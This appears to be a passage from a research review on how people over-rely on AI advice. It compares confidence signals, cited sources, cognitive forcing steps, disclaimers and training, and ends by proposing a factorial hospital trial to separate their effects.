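In the example with 1,000 answers, the light stays off for ten wrong answers. A user who once checked every answer but now checks only the flagged ones will miss all ten. A warning light is itself an automated aid, so people can become complacent about it too.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people picked which of three cities a photo showed, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

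| AI's average confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from advice | Noticed that confidence was too low or too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Participants lost about two-fifths of the benefit of the advice when confidence was off by ten points on average, and most of them never noticed.

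A second experiment, with another 126 people, added what was in effect a short course on the signal. During practice, participants learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback on every answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its right advice more often, and their final results did not improve significantly. Like the Estonian pupils, they seem to have learned more about distrusting the AI than about using it well. A more specific lesson, such as subtracting ten points from every confidence score, might have worked, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

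### Expressed uncertainty and cited sources

An assistant can also express doubt in its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". But they relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although the two phrases mean much the same. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Even so, wording clearly has a large effect, and an assistant that sounds certain when it is wrong will do harm.

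Labels on a realistic screen had much less influence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources, and others had none of these. The type of indicator changed trust only slightly, and the differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at an average of 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the experiment measured how much indicators sway people but not how much an accurate one would help.

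In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that people interpreted an AI's stated confidence differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to verify it. A course could correct such misunderstandings in a minute, which is one reason to expect training and confidence signals to work better together.

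Sources let users check an LLM's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight two-option questions with an LLM's help. Half of the LLM's answers were wrong.

| What came with the LLM's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Three sources | 73% | 68% |
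| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants found wrong answers more convincing than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what good support should do.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened one got 37% of questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened sources also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). Participants chose whether to look, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to other differences between the two groups. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, while those an assistant cites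 sometimes aren't. Warren and colleagues describe research in which people engaged more with sources when a drop-down button showed the evidence than when they had to follow a link. A hospital could apply this by showing the relevant line from the chart beside each statement in a summary.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score. Others saw the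 suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the much larger gain on meals where it was wrong. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so making people wait may be as useful as making them answer first.

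The benefit was also uneven. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop could be due to chance. The first group nevertheless liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform better with the designs they trusted and liked less, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys could remove the most useful version.

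Newer assistants often show a plan before they act, so designers can also interrupt the user at that point. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such interruptions with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although users found them more helpful. Asking both kinds was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. For an assistant that sends messages, one good question about the plan, such as which patient the assistant has assumed the message is for, may be better than a long checklist.

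### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three kinds of support in one experiment. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and two photos of jars in which to estimate the number of beans or sweets. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. A control group got plain advice. The others saw one of three changes:

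- a standard disclaimer after each answer, reminding them to verify it;
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability;
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that they had to work it out.

On the logic questions, the results for people whose first answer differed from the advice were:

| Support | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | d′ |
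|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

(The d′ values, which measure discrimination, follow from the group averages.) Highlighting and withheld answers significantly increased how often people rejected bad advice, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the rates at which people followed good and bad advice (P = 0.04).

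This result is surprising because a disclaimer that is the same under every answer can't show people which answers to check. The disclaimer may have reminded people to compare the advice with the answer they had just worked out. The improvement may also have been due to chance, since Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks and found no significant improvement in the other 11. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer over time.

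In the jar task, none of the supports improved that ratio. When answers were withheld, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. People's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was about 0.3 with plain advice and slightly lower with withheld answers. They were more reluctant to use any advice, perhaps because working out the number took effort.

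None of the supports significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Participants rated all three as less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice, so asking users how sure they are would be a poor way to tell whether they had judged the advice correctly.

### Automatic help and help on demand

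Help that supplies answers can weaken the skills people need to check them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess students. All of them received automatic tips at important moments, and one randomly chosen group also had a button they could press for help whenever they wanted. Students without the button improved by 64%, while those with it improved by 30%.

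Students with the button played better during training but worse when tested without AI. This harm was smaller for motivated students, but being good at chess did not reduce it. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. They asked for help about 5 times per game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth, although they knew they were relying on it too much. A lesson warning people about dependence may therefore do little if they can still get the answer with one click.

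According to the project's *Research platform overview*, the automatic tips alerted students to a critical position, while the button revealed a move. The group with the button therefore had stronger help as well as more control, so the result doesn't show that people always choose the wrong moment to ask for help. To separate the effect of control from that of stronger help, the researchers would need a third group that could request alerts but not moves.

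The experiment measured learning, not whether students caught an AI's mistakes. Its results still favour showing users where to think over doing the thinking for them. A red light beside a diagnosis resembles the chess alert, because the physician still has to find the error. A second AI that silently corrects the diagnosis resembles the button. Silent correction could still be better if it catches more errors, but physicians might then become less reliable at noticing the ones it misses.

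### Comparing the costs and benefits

No experiment described here directly compared a training course with help during use on the same task, so the evidence can't show which makes users more accurate. With both, people often follow less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its right advice. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) warn that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advise developers to test them with users. The advantage of help during use is that a good signal can make people more suspicious of some answers without making them more suspicious of all of them.

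Training takes time once, but support takes time at every use, so after 120 uses a 30-second wait has taken as long as an hour-long course. A signal can take much less time. In the example with 1,000 answers, checking the 135 flagged ones for three minutes each takes less than seven hours, compared with 50 hours to check everything. A course that taught users to make each check in two minutes would save another two and a quarter hours, so training and support can each reduce the time the other takes.

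Annoyance matters more for help at the moment of use than for training, because users encounter the help every day. People who dislike a compulsory course can finish it and move on, but those who dislike having to give their own answer first may type anything to get past the prompt. A hospital could limit this by asking for a first answer only when the light is red or the assistant is about to act.

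Warnings lose their effect when people see them too often, much as training does when people forget it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and links this to alert fatigue among physicians. The experiments on use-time support provide little evidence about this problem because they were so short. The physician trial took about 75 minutes, and the median session lasted about 15 minutes in the experiment with sources and less than ten in the one with disclaimers. Support that works for the first few answers may have no effect after several hundred.

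Dependence is harder to see because it appears only when the support is missing. Someone who has learned to check whenever a light turns red may check nothing in a tool without lights, such as a chatbot on a phone. By contrast, people can use their training with another tool if they remember it and the other tool fails in similar ways.

### A trial that would separate their effects

No published experiment appears to have compared users given training on an assistant's errors, a signal that shows which answers to check, both, or neither. All the physicians in the 2026 trial were trained, so the trial tested the cues only as an addition to training. All of Li's participants saw confidence scores, and those with and without training on the scores were in separate experiments.

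*Knowing About Knowing* came closest to comparing training with help at the moment of use. In a two-by-two design, participants solved logic problems with AI advice, with or without a tutorial beforehand, and with or without explanations that highlighted the words behind the advice. In the tutorial, they solved four problems, two with misleading advice, and learned why their wrong answers were wrong. But the tutorial was mainly meant to correct people's opinion of their own ability, and the highlighting showed how the AI had reached an answer without indicating whether that answer was likely to be wrong.

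A hospital could adapt this design, which is called a factorial trial, to an assistant that summarises charts. It would randomly assign clinicians to one of four groups and have them check summaries of old charts with seeded errors, so that no patient was at risk. Clinicians without error training would take an equally long course on the assistant's features. Suppose that these were the shares of errors caught:

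| | No signal | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Course on features | 40% | 60% |
| Course on errors | 50% | ? |

Training alone adds 10 points and the signal alone adds 20. If their effects simply add up, the last group will catch 70%. The interaction measures any departure from that:

interaction = (both − signal only) − (training only − neither)

If the last group catches 85%, the interaction is +15 points, and the course has probably taught people what to do when the light comes on. If it catches 62%, the interaction is −8 points, and the course adds almost nothing once people have the light. The hospital would have to do the same calculation for correct statements that clinicians accept.

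The trial would have to be larger than most trials so far. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the course or the signal of the same size. If scores varied as much as they did in the 2026 physician trial, a trial of about 100 physicians would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 7.6 points, but it would take about 400 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

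The signal should be wrong at a realistic rate, sometimes showing green beside a wrong statement. The summaries should also contain some of the assistant's own errors, found in an earlier audit, because a signal may detect seeded errors more easily. After three months of ordinary use, clinicians could repeat the exercise with new charts, first with their usual arrangement and then with the signal switched off for everyone. This would show whether the effect of the course had faded and whether people had stopped noticing the light. If, with the signal off, clinicians who had used the light caught fewer errors than those who had never had it, they had probably come to depend on it. Comparing those with and without error training would show whether the course had protected them from this.
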